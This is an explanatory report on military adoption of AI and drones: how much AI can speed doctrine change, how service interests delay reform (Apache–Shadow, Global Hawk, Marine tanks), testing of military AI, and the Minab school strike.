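Making 80 percent of the work twice as fast saves as much time as making 40 percent of it instant. A modest improvement in training or production could therefore save more time than another large increase in planning speed.

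The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but real steps overlap. Suppose writers draft manuals while factories build drones, so that five of the eight AI-assisted years overlap with slower work. Only the other three years then add to the total, so doing the AI-assisted work ten times faster cuts the total to 17.3 years instead of 12.8.

Overlap can also save time. If AI gives units a usable draft early, they can start rehearsing before the final manual comes out.

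The formula also treats the amount of slow work as fixed, which may be its biggest weakness. Suppose the twelve slow years include five two-year rounds of field exercises. If cheap war games eliminated enough bad ideas beforehand, two rounds might be enough. The change would take six fewer years, even though each round still took two years.

### Could much stronger AI compress the rest?

People who expect very fast change can argue that much stronger AI might remove slow steps altogether instead of feeding more work into them. In *Effects of AI-Enhanced Decision-Making on Air Force Doctrine*, a finalist in an Air Force essay contest, White (2024) imagines an AI that would automate every phase of targeting, up to whatever limit commanders would accept. It would take in a commander's objectives, rank the targets, assign the weapons and assess the damage.

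The argument is much stronger for a force made mostly of autonomous machines. New FPV pilots need months of training, but a service could send a software update to ten thousand drones overnight. The US Navy's last and hardest carrier problem was getting many crews to work together under fire, and drones could practice that in simulation millions of times. Strong AI might also design weapons that existing factories can build, and give young commanders some of the judgment that officers now take twenty years to acquire. On this view, the carrier and precision-strike timelines mostly reflect how slowly people and organizations learn, so they are weak evidence about how fast a force could change if software did most of the learning.

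White's essay also contains one of the best objections, which is that an AI that finds and attacks targets this quickly could use up electronics and other supplies faster than factories replace them. White therefore recommends stockpiling them as armies stockpile ammunition. When guided bombs ran short in Afghanistan, AI might have helped the Pentagon plan its second production line, but people would still have had to build it and train its workers. Robots could eventually do much of that work, but other factories would have to build the robots first.

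Other delays come from institutions. Commanders decide how much authority to give machines, and legislatures decide when to vote on budgets. Governments can remove such delays when they are frightened enough, as Ukraine's did. A rival's success with a simulation-trained drone force might frighten a government enough to do the same, but politicians and officers would still have to make the decisions.

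Drones that have practiced a million times in simulation against one kind of jamming may still fail against another, and only an exercise or a battle will reveal the failure.

AI could most plausibly shorten the process for a new force with few people, and least plausibly for an army that has to retrain hundreds of thousands of soldiers. A speedup would also depend on drones that can reliably fight without a pilot, which nobody, including Ukraine, had by late 2026. The results that doctrine writers and battle planners got from AI in 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence against such a speedup, because they used AI to assist with the old sequence of steps rather than to skip any of them.

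### When models change faster than manuals

The US Air Force published a doctrine note on AI in April 2025 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Sixteen months later, the Pentagon added a military version of ChatGPT to its AI platform (Oliverio, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). Under Hegseth's rule, new commercial models should reach the force within 30 days of public release. Even a manual written in 11 months could come out after the models its writers tested were gone.

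This does little harm to general guidance. According to the summary in *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (Peck, 2026), the Army uses *How the Army Fights*, its 46-page guide of October 2026, to tell forces to disrupt the enemy's command and control, strike with firepower, assault with ground troops and endure the enemy's response. None of that depends on which model a headquarters uses.

Narrower rules, such as how many targets one officer can review in an hour or which errors to look for, can go out of date when the software changes. Suppose reviewers have learned that their software often misjudges the weather. The next version handles weather well but sometimes misidentifies ambulances as army trucks. Until someone retrains them, the reviewers will keep looking for weather errors and may miss the new ones.

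One solution is to keep lasting rules in the manual and issue each model with a short sheet listing its known faults and the tests it has passed. The Pentagon's new software rules already require a record of the models and versions that programmers use. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command is constantly refining how people oversee AI. *Small Unit Leader's Guide for Training and Winning with New Technology* (Bonnell and Perez, 2026) gives small-unit leaders general principles for becoming fluent in new technology, and these should outlast any one device. China's armed forces have chosen to supplement their doctrine every year.

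However, a brigade can't rehearse with a new sheet every month. A service could let its office software change freely while keeping the same tested model in its weapons for a year. Crews would then know their equipment well, but they might face an enemy with a newer model.

Frequent revision also leaves more outdated manuals in the files that AI searches. At Fort Leavenworth, an AI tool based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the subject.

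## Do organizational interests block the change today?

Organizational interests slow an armed service's adoption of AI and steer it toward tools that help existing weapons and staffs, but they seldom stop it outright. Software that speeds up planning threatens few headquarters jobs, whereas a large drone force would compete with pilots and tank crews for money and people, and with the companies and towns that depend on their equipment. All of these groups have reasons to object, and some of their objections are sound.

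### Which barriers are interests?

Steckler lists eight barriers to military AI. Some are organizational interests, and others are engineering or supply problems. The difference matters because a defense secretary can overrule a general who opposes the change but can't fix a technical limit, such as short battery life, by giving an order.

| Barrier | Example from Steckler | Mainly interests? |
|---|---|---|
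| Technical problems | Uncrewed ships detect whales and dolphins less well than sailors do | No |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as aids for helicopter pilots | Yes |
| Bureaucratic processes | Half a century of reforms to weapons buying brought only minor improvements | Partly |
| Political obstacles | Lawmakers defended a troubled warship program that supported thousands of jobs | Yes |
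| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Mostly no |
| Testing and evaluation | THAAD, a missile defense system, began tests in 1995 and reached units in 2008 | No |
| Integration complexities | Controllers have to keep drones, aircraft and artillery fire apart | Partly |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | No |

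By this count, interests are the main factor in two of the eight barriers and contribute to several others. Large contractors, for example, have a long history of blocking or buying up smaller competitors, which makes the industrial problem worse. Even the political barrier is only partly self-interest, since the Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 had nothing obvious to gain from stopping it.

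Ukraine's generals have dropped most of their objections to drones, but the drones still need pilots. Removing organizational opposition would therefore speed up the purchase and use of drones much more than it would speed up full autonomy.

### Apaches and Shadows

The US Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones shows how a service can adopt a new machine without changing how it fights. The first trial came in Iraq in 2006, when Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apaches. The drones could watch an area continuously and extend radio contact beyond the line of sight. The task force kept upgrading their hardware and software and assigned crewed and uncrewed aircraft according to each mission's needs. One Apache pilot, Jamie LaValley, told Steckler that the pairing felt like "the future of warfare."

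The report of these gains comes from the commander in charge. The insurgents also had little that could stop a drone, so the experiment did not show what would happen in a war against a modern army. But it was promising enough to deserve a serious follow-up.

The Army returned to the idea in 2014, mainly because it was retiring the OH-58, a Vietnam-era scout helicopter, and needed something else to find targets for the Apaches. It chose the Shadow drone, which infantry brigades already used for reconnaissance. Soldiers knew the aircraft, and its manufacturer had designed it so that an Apache pilot could take control of it. An officer in the first combined squadron to deploy said the aim was to give Shadow operators "a gun pilot mentality," but nobody seems to have considered whether the Apache pilots should also change how they worked.

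The Shadow drone could not keep up with the Apache helicopter. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, said infantry units had considered the drone a "valued asset" in its limited scouting role, but it was "just a liability" to aviation units.

A drone built for the job might have worked better, but Army aviation had a reason not to want a larger drone program. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, said the service already had thousands of drones and warned, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Lundy was clearly expressing a budget interest, although he was also responsible for helicopters and had a duty to keep enough of them.

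The pairing survived until 2025, partly because officers gained more by making it look successful than by criticizing it. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing the end of the program, the Army was still publishing papers that praised it. Company commanders who left their Shadows at home had no good way to tell the people in charge why.

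Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods and then clings to the ones it adopts. That culture helps explain why the Army chose the Shadow drone and took eleven years to give it up, but the drone's poor results were partly due to engineering problems.

### The drone that Congress kept

Congress can keep a weapon that a service wants to retire, and it has done this for drones as well as crewed aircraft. In early 2011, the US Air Force proposed retiring its 33 U-2 spy planes and replacing them with the Block 30 version of the Global Hawk surveillance drone. Congress refused. By the end of the year, the Air Force wanted to keep the U-2s and put the Block 30s into storage instead.

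It had good reasons, according to an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity. The price of one Global Hawk had risen from about $88 million in 2001 to $223 million in 2012. The Pentagon's chief tester had found the Block 30 "not operationally effective" for the near-continuous surveillance it was supposed to provide. Retiring the Block 30 would have saved $2.5 billion over five years.

Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, gave lawmakers a flier that listed 303 suppliers in 36 states. A company-backed website let visitors look up the suppliers in each congressional district and email their representatives. Howard McKeon, whose California district included the final assembly plant, chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Northrop's employees and political action committee gave him at least $113,000 from 2009 on, compared with $28,950 in the previous four years.

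Congress ordered the Air Force to keep flying the Block 30s through 2014, at about $260 million a year, and to buy three more. Roscoe Bartlett, the Republican who drafted the order to keep them flying, later said that colleagues "see the military as a jobs program."

McKeon would have had reason to protect a local factory even without the donations, so they don't prove that Northrop bought the decision. The Air Force had also hurt its own case by arguing for the drone one year and against it the next. Bartlett said the service never convinced the subcommittee that retiring the drone would save money.

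Loyalty to pilots is a weak explanation for the Air Force's position, because the service had just tried to retire the piloted plane. The lawmakers were defending a drone to protect an existing production line, and they would probably have done the same for a crewed aircraft.

The delay eventually ended. Congress let the Air Force retire its four oldest Global Hawks, the Block 20s, in fiscal 2021, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Weighs Planned Global Hawk Block 40 Retirements and Replacement Fielding*. *Beale AFB says farewell to the RQ-4 Global Hawk Block 30* (Adelan, 2022) describes how the last Global Hawk at Beale Air Force Base in California left in July 2022 as the service gave up the Block 30s. That was about ten years after the first attempt. The Air Force kept the newest version, the Block 40.

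Lawmakers also had a military argument. C4ISRNET's *Air Force once again asks Congress to let it mothball oldest RQ-4* quotes the armed services committees' concern about retiring aircraft "without a suitable replacement capability in place." The Air Force's intended replacement is classified, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the committees were right.

Congress still stops the Air Force from retiring some of the aircraft it wants to retire. The defense bill for 2026 extended the ban on retiring Global Hawks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Defense Bill, Congress Rejects Bid to Retire A-10s, F-15Es*. The Air Force also wanted to retire all 162 of its A-10s, slow attack planes that it considers unsuited to a war against modern air defenses. The bill required it to keep at least 103, at a cost of roughly $270 million.

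That amount is about 0.03 percent of the roughly $1 trillion Congress appropriated for defense in 2026, so keeping old planes does not by itself leave AI without money. The people may matter more than the money, because pilots and mechanics who have to keep A-10s flying can't retrain for something else.

New programs can face the opposite problem because they don't yet have factories or voters supporting them. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler he felt "punched in the face for 30 minutes" when he asked a House subcommittee to fund it. The members wanted a line-by-line account of spending on work whose results nobody could predict. Lawmakers have a duty to ask how money will be spent, but a detailed budget is easier to write for an aircraft already in production than for an experiment.

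### Careers in drones and AI

Soldiers who specialize in drones or AI have had weaker prospects than those in older specialties. Steckler points out that the Army's drone operators are enlisted soldiers who are paid less than helicopter pilots. The Army expects the operators to be technical and tactical experts, but they still do the chores that go with junior rank. Participants in the Army's AI Scholar program have had worse promotion results than the Army at large. One likely reason is that technical work takes time away from the troop commands that promotion boards tend to reward.

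Jacob Gaskill's career shows how a service can waste a skill it has paid for. Gaskill had been a bomb disposal technician for more than a decade before joining the Army Software Factory, where soldiers learn to write software and fix problems for the service. As that tour was ending in 2025, Gaskill faced a return to bomb disposal, according to DefenseScoop. Sergeants, unlike officers, could not apply to stay in software.

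The Army has since created one. Gaskill and six others graduated from the warrant officer school in June 2026 and became software technicians (Morris 2026, *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*). Warrant officers are technical specialists who rank between sergeants and lieutenants.

Several other career fields are new. Recruits are training as tactical drone specialists under job code 15X, and Task & Purpose describes a robotics warrant officer specialty that could take in former Shadow operators. The Army's special warfare school graduated its first class of robotics and technology integrators on May 29, 2026 (Wasickanin (2026), in *Forging Overmatch*).

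On October 31, 2025, the Army created an officer field for AI and machine learning, called 49B. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that officers with a few years of service could apply in early 2026 and would move into the field by October. They receive graduate-level training, and the strongest candidates already have advanced technical backgrounds, according to AUSA's *Army Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path*. Steckler expects these standards to produce too few officers. He also notes that the new robotics technicians will not serve below brigade level, so a company commander with a drone problem may have no specialist to ask.

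These fields should keep more experts in uniform, but Rosen's theory requires a promotion path to the highest ranks. Warrant officers don't become generals, and an officer who moved into 49B in 2026 after eight years of service might reach the lowest general rank around 2042, if promotion boards value the field as highly as infantry or aviation. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would add a four-star post, though its first commander will have to come from an older specialty.

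The branch that owns the new specialists also matters. The deputy commander of the Army's aviation center presented the 15X specialty at a drone summit in February 2026 (Hamilton, 2026, *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future*). Aviators know a lot about sharing airspace and keeping aircraft safe, but their branch also tried to make the Shadow an accessory to the Apache, and it could do the same to the next drone.

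### Do young officers distrust the machines?

If distrust of AI were part of military identity, future officers should show some of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or younger and had some university education.

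Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst recommended an identification, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training.

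The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. Automation bias means switching to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it, and algorithm aversion means not following correct advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

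The cadets were less than half as likely to let the AI mislead them. They also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was not (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

They were more excited about AI than the public was, but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

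The aversion figures are harder to interpret because the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 520 easier trials that should have included AI advice. A cadet who was right the first time had no reason to switch, so 44 percent probably overstates real distrust.

The cadets' lower automation bias may also have causes other than military training. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, about as good as guessing, so the cadets had more reason to trust themselves. The gap in automation bias remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and only 45 percent of the invited cadets took part.

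The study's larger limit here is that cadets have no branch or budget to defend yet. The study suggests that the Army is not recruiting people who dislike AI, but it can't show how the same people will feel about AI after fifteen years as helicopter pilots, when drones may threaten to replace their squadron.

### The Marines give up their tanks

The best evidence that armed forces can change despite organizational interests comes from the US Marine Corps. In March 2020 its commandant, General David Berger, published Force Design 2030, a plan to prepare for a war with China among the islands of the western Pacific. Berger eliminated all three tank battalions and most of the cannon artillery, and shifted money to missiles and drones. The Marines began handing their tanks to the Army that summer and had closed the battalions by the end of 2021.

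More than 20 retired generals, including former commandants, campaigned against the plan in 2022. They argued that the Corps was giving up proven weapons before it had replacements and might be unable to fight a different kind of war. After experiments, Berger made some changes, such as keeping seven cannon batteries instead of five, but he did not bring back the tanks. The next commandant, General Eric Smith, continued the plan.

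The Marines formed their first regiment for island warfare in Hawaii in 2022 and a second in Okinawa in 2023. In 2025 they took a new antiship missile launcher, mounted on a driverless truck, to the northern Philippines for an exercise. The small landing ships needed to move these regiments between islands fell behind schedule, and the Navy canceled its first competition to build them in late 2024 because the bids were too expensive. The critics were therefore partly right that replacements were missing, though more tanks would not have solved that problem.

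Berger had advantages that an Army or Air Force chief would lack. Tank crews were a small part of a service whose members think of themselves as infantry, and the Corps could spend the savings on its own new weapons. The fiercest opponents had retired, so they no longer controlled promotions.

No tank factory depended on the Marines either. But when the Army proposed in 2011 to save $3 billion by pausing refurbishment of its Abrams tanks, Congress blocked the plan after the manufacturer, General Dynamics, lobbied against it, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Army also owns thousands of tanks and can't simply hand them to someone else.

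### Australia's slower route

In the Australian Army, Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 officers and one civil servant about AI for command and control. Most of the officers liked the idea of faster decisions but doubted that the Army could carry it out. The researchers found neither a revolt against the idea nor a bold reformer promoting it.

Their doubts came from experience. One officer called the current digital command program "our third go." Equipping one brigade could take up to three years. The Army had bought command software from an Israeli company and hoped to connect it to American communications equipment. In a 2017 exercise, a commander insisted on using the software although the staff could not make it work, so they used it to brief the commander and did the real planning another way.

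The officers were objecting to a tool that didn't work, though an outsider might have mistaken their objections for resistance to technology. Some also worried that AI would be used to cut staff or leave officers with whatever jobs machines couldn't do.

The Army responded with modest steps. It merged separate purchasing programs, created an office to coordinate robotics, and hired Microsoft to develop software that transcribes spoken radio messages. The software fits into an existing headquarters without threatening anyone's command.

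The study is limited evidence of a smooth transition. The Australian Army's research center helped fund it, and most of the change it describes was still only planned. AI for headquarters is also an easy change to accept. The same officers might have agreed less readily to a proposal to replace their armored vehicles with drones.

### Delay and direction

Organizational interests can delay a change for years when the people who would lose from it also control the decision. The Block 30 Global Hawk survived about ten years after the Air Force first tried to retire it, and the Apache–Shadow pairing lasted eleven years. The Marine Corps needed less than two years to close its tank battalions because the commandant wanted the change and few serving Marines could stop it. Each case also had other causes, so these durations are a rough guide to how long interests alone can delay a change.

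Interests have a stronger effect on which kinds of AI a service adopts first. Planning software needs no new branch, and a drone that flies beside a piloted jet gives the pilot more to command, but a large force of cheap drones would have to take people and training time from other parts of the service. A committee from the services chose the aircraft for Replicator, which also delivered mostly an existing munition. Self-interest was only one possible reason for that.

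Larger budgets can weaken resistance, because a service can buy drones without giving up helicopters. Larger budgets can also let it avoid choosing between the two, as happened with bombers and carriers after 1950. Steckler warns that extra money may go to the expensive systems the Pentagon already knows how to buy.

Some contractors now have a strong interest in more AI. Venture capitalists invested nearly $50 billion in defense technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a year a decade earlier, and the companies they fund want to sell autonomous weapons. Firms such as Anduril and Shield AI have begun buying smaller companies, much as the older contractors did. Shanahan expects that these firms may try to "buy their competition or destroy them in the halls of the White House" as they grow.

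Their lobbying could help the Pentagon overcome the defenders of older weapons. But the Global Hawk was also once a new kind of aircraft. By 2012 it had suppliers in 36 states, and it became hard to retire. The same could happen with a drone whose software is out of date within a year.

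## What goes wrong when a military changes too fast?

Officers who resist a new way of fighting are sometimes right. A service that changes too fast can give up skills it still needs, or send people to war with equipment that fails. AI adds to the danger because one software update can put the same fault into every headquarters or drone that uses it. But waiting also gets people killed, and soldiers can safely find the faults in some cheap systems by using them.

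### How innovation can weaken a force

The political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues in *Dangerous Changes* (2022) that military innovation can make a force worse at fighting, especially when a state has more commitments than it can pay for. Scholars have mostly assumed that innovation helps.

Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, explains how rapid change goes wrong. As commitments grow and budgets shrink, senior officers gamble on a radically new capability that they hope will close the gap. They have no spare money, so they cut older forces to pay for it before they have good evidence that it works. In war, the service finds that the new capability can't do the job alone, and its units have to relearn the older methods under fire. The retired generals who opposed the Marine Corps' decision to give up its tanks made a similar argument.

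Kuo's main case is British armor in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. Tuck (2023) recounts that between the wars, the British Army created an Experimental Mechanized Force, held inventive exercises and wrote a doctrine of fast maneuver. But it relied too heavily on tanks and neglected combined arms, in which tanks, infantry and artillery protect each other. In the desert, British tanks repeatedly attacked without enough support, and German antitank guns destroyed them. Most British tanks in 1941 had no high-explosive shell for their main gun, so they could do little against gun crews at long range. The British won at El Alamein in late 1942 with massed artillery and infantry, much as they had fought in 1918.

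Other historians blame neglect. Aspects of History's *The Decline of the British Army Between the Wars* argues that the Army had no clear strategic plan and that the public and government were unprepared for another big war. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of the period says that cooperation between aircraft and ground troops did not regain its 1918 level until 1942–43. Such a neglected army might have lost its skills even if nobody had proposed a tank force. The British had routed a much larger Italian army in the winter of 1940–41, so their methods failed mainly against a more capable enemy.

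The British case therefore shows that a military can reform boldly and still lose, but it is weaker evidence that the reforms caused the defeats. The Pentomic division, another of Kuo's cases, fits the theory better because the U.S. Army chose to give up soldiers and artillery and soon reversed the decision.

### Bomber engines and a rifle

The Army Air Forces ordered more than 1,600 B-29 bombers before the first one flew. The engines caught fire in test flights, and in February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype in Seattle, killing the test pilot, Edmund Allen, and everyone else aboard. The Army Air Forces kept building the bombers while engineers worked on the engine cooling. On the first combat mission, against Bangkok in June 1944, five of about 98 bombers crashed, none because of enemy fire.

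Testing had revealed the bomber's engine fires, and commanders knowingly accepted the risk. More testing would have given engineers time to fix the engines, but it would also have kept the bomber out of part of the war's last year.

The Army had less excuse with the M-16 rifle. In 1964 it switched the rifle's cartridges to a gunpowder that made the rifle fire faster and left more residue, both of which made jams more likely. When the manufacturer, Colt, had trouble meeting the Army's requirements with the new powder, the Army let Colt test rifles with the old powder. Troops in Vietnam mostly got the new powder. They also had too few cleaning kits, and their rifles' chambers lacked the chrome plating that resists corrosion. Some died with jammed rifles beside them. A House subcommittee led by Richard Ichord investigated in 1967 and harshly criticized the Army. The rifle became much more reliable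 after the Army added the plating and issued cleaning kits.

Testers could have caught the M-16's faults cheaply by firing the rifle in heat and mud, with the cartridges soldiers would receive, and cleaning it only as often as soldiers in combat could.

### What must a test of military AI show?

Most military AI doesn't learn during a mission and changes only when somebody changes it. But engineers can't predict from a model's design how it will handle a scene unlike those in its training data, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. Testers therefore have to run each system on many cases and count the errors.

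Testers need about 3,000 independent cases without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that targeting software makes fewer than one error in 1,000. This is because a system with a true error rate of *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1−*p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Even at one error in 1,000, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would hit about 13 wrong targets if nobody caught the errors.

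The 3,000 test cases also have to resemble the conditions of the war. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites 2024 figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer models are probably better, but such a drop would still not be visible in an average score. The enemy will try to cause errors, so testers need people who try to fool the system.

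Tests of an AI system then have to include the people who use it. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kreps writes that the ship's Aegis combat system performed as designed, but the crew misread ambiguous signals under stress. A test of Maven with its users would plant wrong targets among the right ones and count how many a tired officer catches at wartime speed. Kreps also wants every AI recommendation to carry a record of the model version and the evidence behind it, so that investigators can later work out what went wrong.

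A new AI model needs new tests, or the Pentagon will repeat the Army's mistake of testing one powder and issuing another. A computer can quickly run 3,000 stored images through the model if people have already labeled them correctly, but flying 3,000 drone missions at 100 a day would take a month.

GAO has recommended changes to weapons testing that would help with this, such as involving testers from the start, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations.

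### Fewer testers and faster deadlines

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, after failures that included the M-16 and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The armed services run most tests themselves, and a service that wants a weapon has a reason to make its test easy. The office checks whether the tests are realistic and reports the results.

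In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, Military Times (2025) reported. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed weapons delivery, and MeriTalk quotes a promised saving of more than $300 million a year. By POGO's count, the office then dropped 99 programs from its oversight list, including the Army's new rifle.

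GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked expertise in the weapons they oversaw. The staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They have an interest in a larger office, and GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new weapons, according to Military Times (2026).

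The Pentagon was also loosening its rules on AI. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. They think many of these requirements deserved to go, but object that the Pentagon has not built the means to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly.

In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI but did not provide money for this or say which office should ensure it. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

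Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because operators stop using software whose faults surprise them. That is plausible, although operators might instead trust the software too much. Thirty days is probably enough to test a model that summarizes documents but too short for one that helps choose targets, unless evaluators already have the test cases and staff ready.

### What is known about the Minab strike

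The research group Airwars documented 157 deaths, including 123 children, in the strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, while Iranian state media reported 182. Investigators preliminarily found the United States responsible, but the Pentagon had not released its full findings by late November, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

The school is on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. American intelligence data wrongly labeled the school a military target, and Völkerrechtsblog reports that nobody appears to have checked the label well enough against newer images. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but targeters missed the note because their systems were not connected. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied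 to strike* that senior commanders, wanting targets quickly, also bypassed database warnings that intelligence was badly outdated.

It is less clear whether AI played a part. Maven helped produce the first day's targets, but no public evidence shows that it, or the Claude model inside it, selected the school. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause. Former officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed old data that people had supplied to Maven. By November O'Connor was citing media reports that listed over-reliance on AI among the causes.

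The best-supported explanation for the recent targeting mistakes is old data and skipped checks, both of which can happen without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) points to earlier American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in Afghanistan in 2021. AI may have contributed to the recent mistakes by producing targets faster than people could check them, but commanders chose to strike at that pace.

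A test of Maven's image recognition would probably have missed the problem, because the error was in the data. To catch it, testers would have had to plant outdated entries in the database and see whether anyone stopped the strike. AI could help by comparing each entry with recent images. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features.

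The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent before the war. The Intercept (2026) reports that the military meanwhile increased its use of AI, including Maven, to reduce civilian harm. This resembles Kuo's account of a service giving up an old capability for an unproven one, although the Pentagon was not short of money.

### When can soldiers test a system by using it?

Hegseth argues for speed because troops need better weapons now. The deadly delay in sending mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq supports his argument. Ukraine's two-week approvals and constant updates show that a force can field drones early and fix or discard the bad ones. Steckler also recommends discarding failures quickly, but wants the Pentagon to modernize testing rather than gut it.

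Whether soldiers can test a system by using it depends on more than its price. They also have to notice a failure, survive it and have another way to do the job. The M-16 was cheap, but by the time soldiers discovered its faults in use, their lives depended on it.

| System | What happens when it fails | Can soldiers test it by using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone aimed at enemy positions | It misses, and the pilot usually sees why | Yes, after a short safety check |
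| Scheduling or transcription software | A user notices and does the job by hand | Yes |
| Rifle or crewed aircraft | The user may die | No |
| Software that proposes targets | A missile may hit the planned building, and the building may be a school | No |
| Drone that chooses its own targets near civilians or friendly troops | It may kill the wrong people before anyone can stop it | No |
| Missile defense | An attack gets through | Only to improve a system that has already passed realistic tests |

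Learning in use also requires a war. Ukraine can keep improving its interceptors because Russia keeps sending drones. Taiwan might get its first real test in the opening hours of an invasion, so it has to rely on exercises and live-fire trials.

A headquarters can still introduce targeting software gradually. Before letting a new model propose targets, it could run the model on last month's targets and compare the results with what analysts now know about each site. But this only works if analysts go back and examine the strikes. According to Cohen's sources, the Pentagon had not ordered the standard in-depth intelligence review of the Minab strike by early July, more than four months later.
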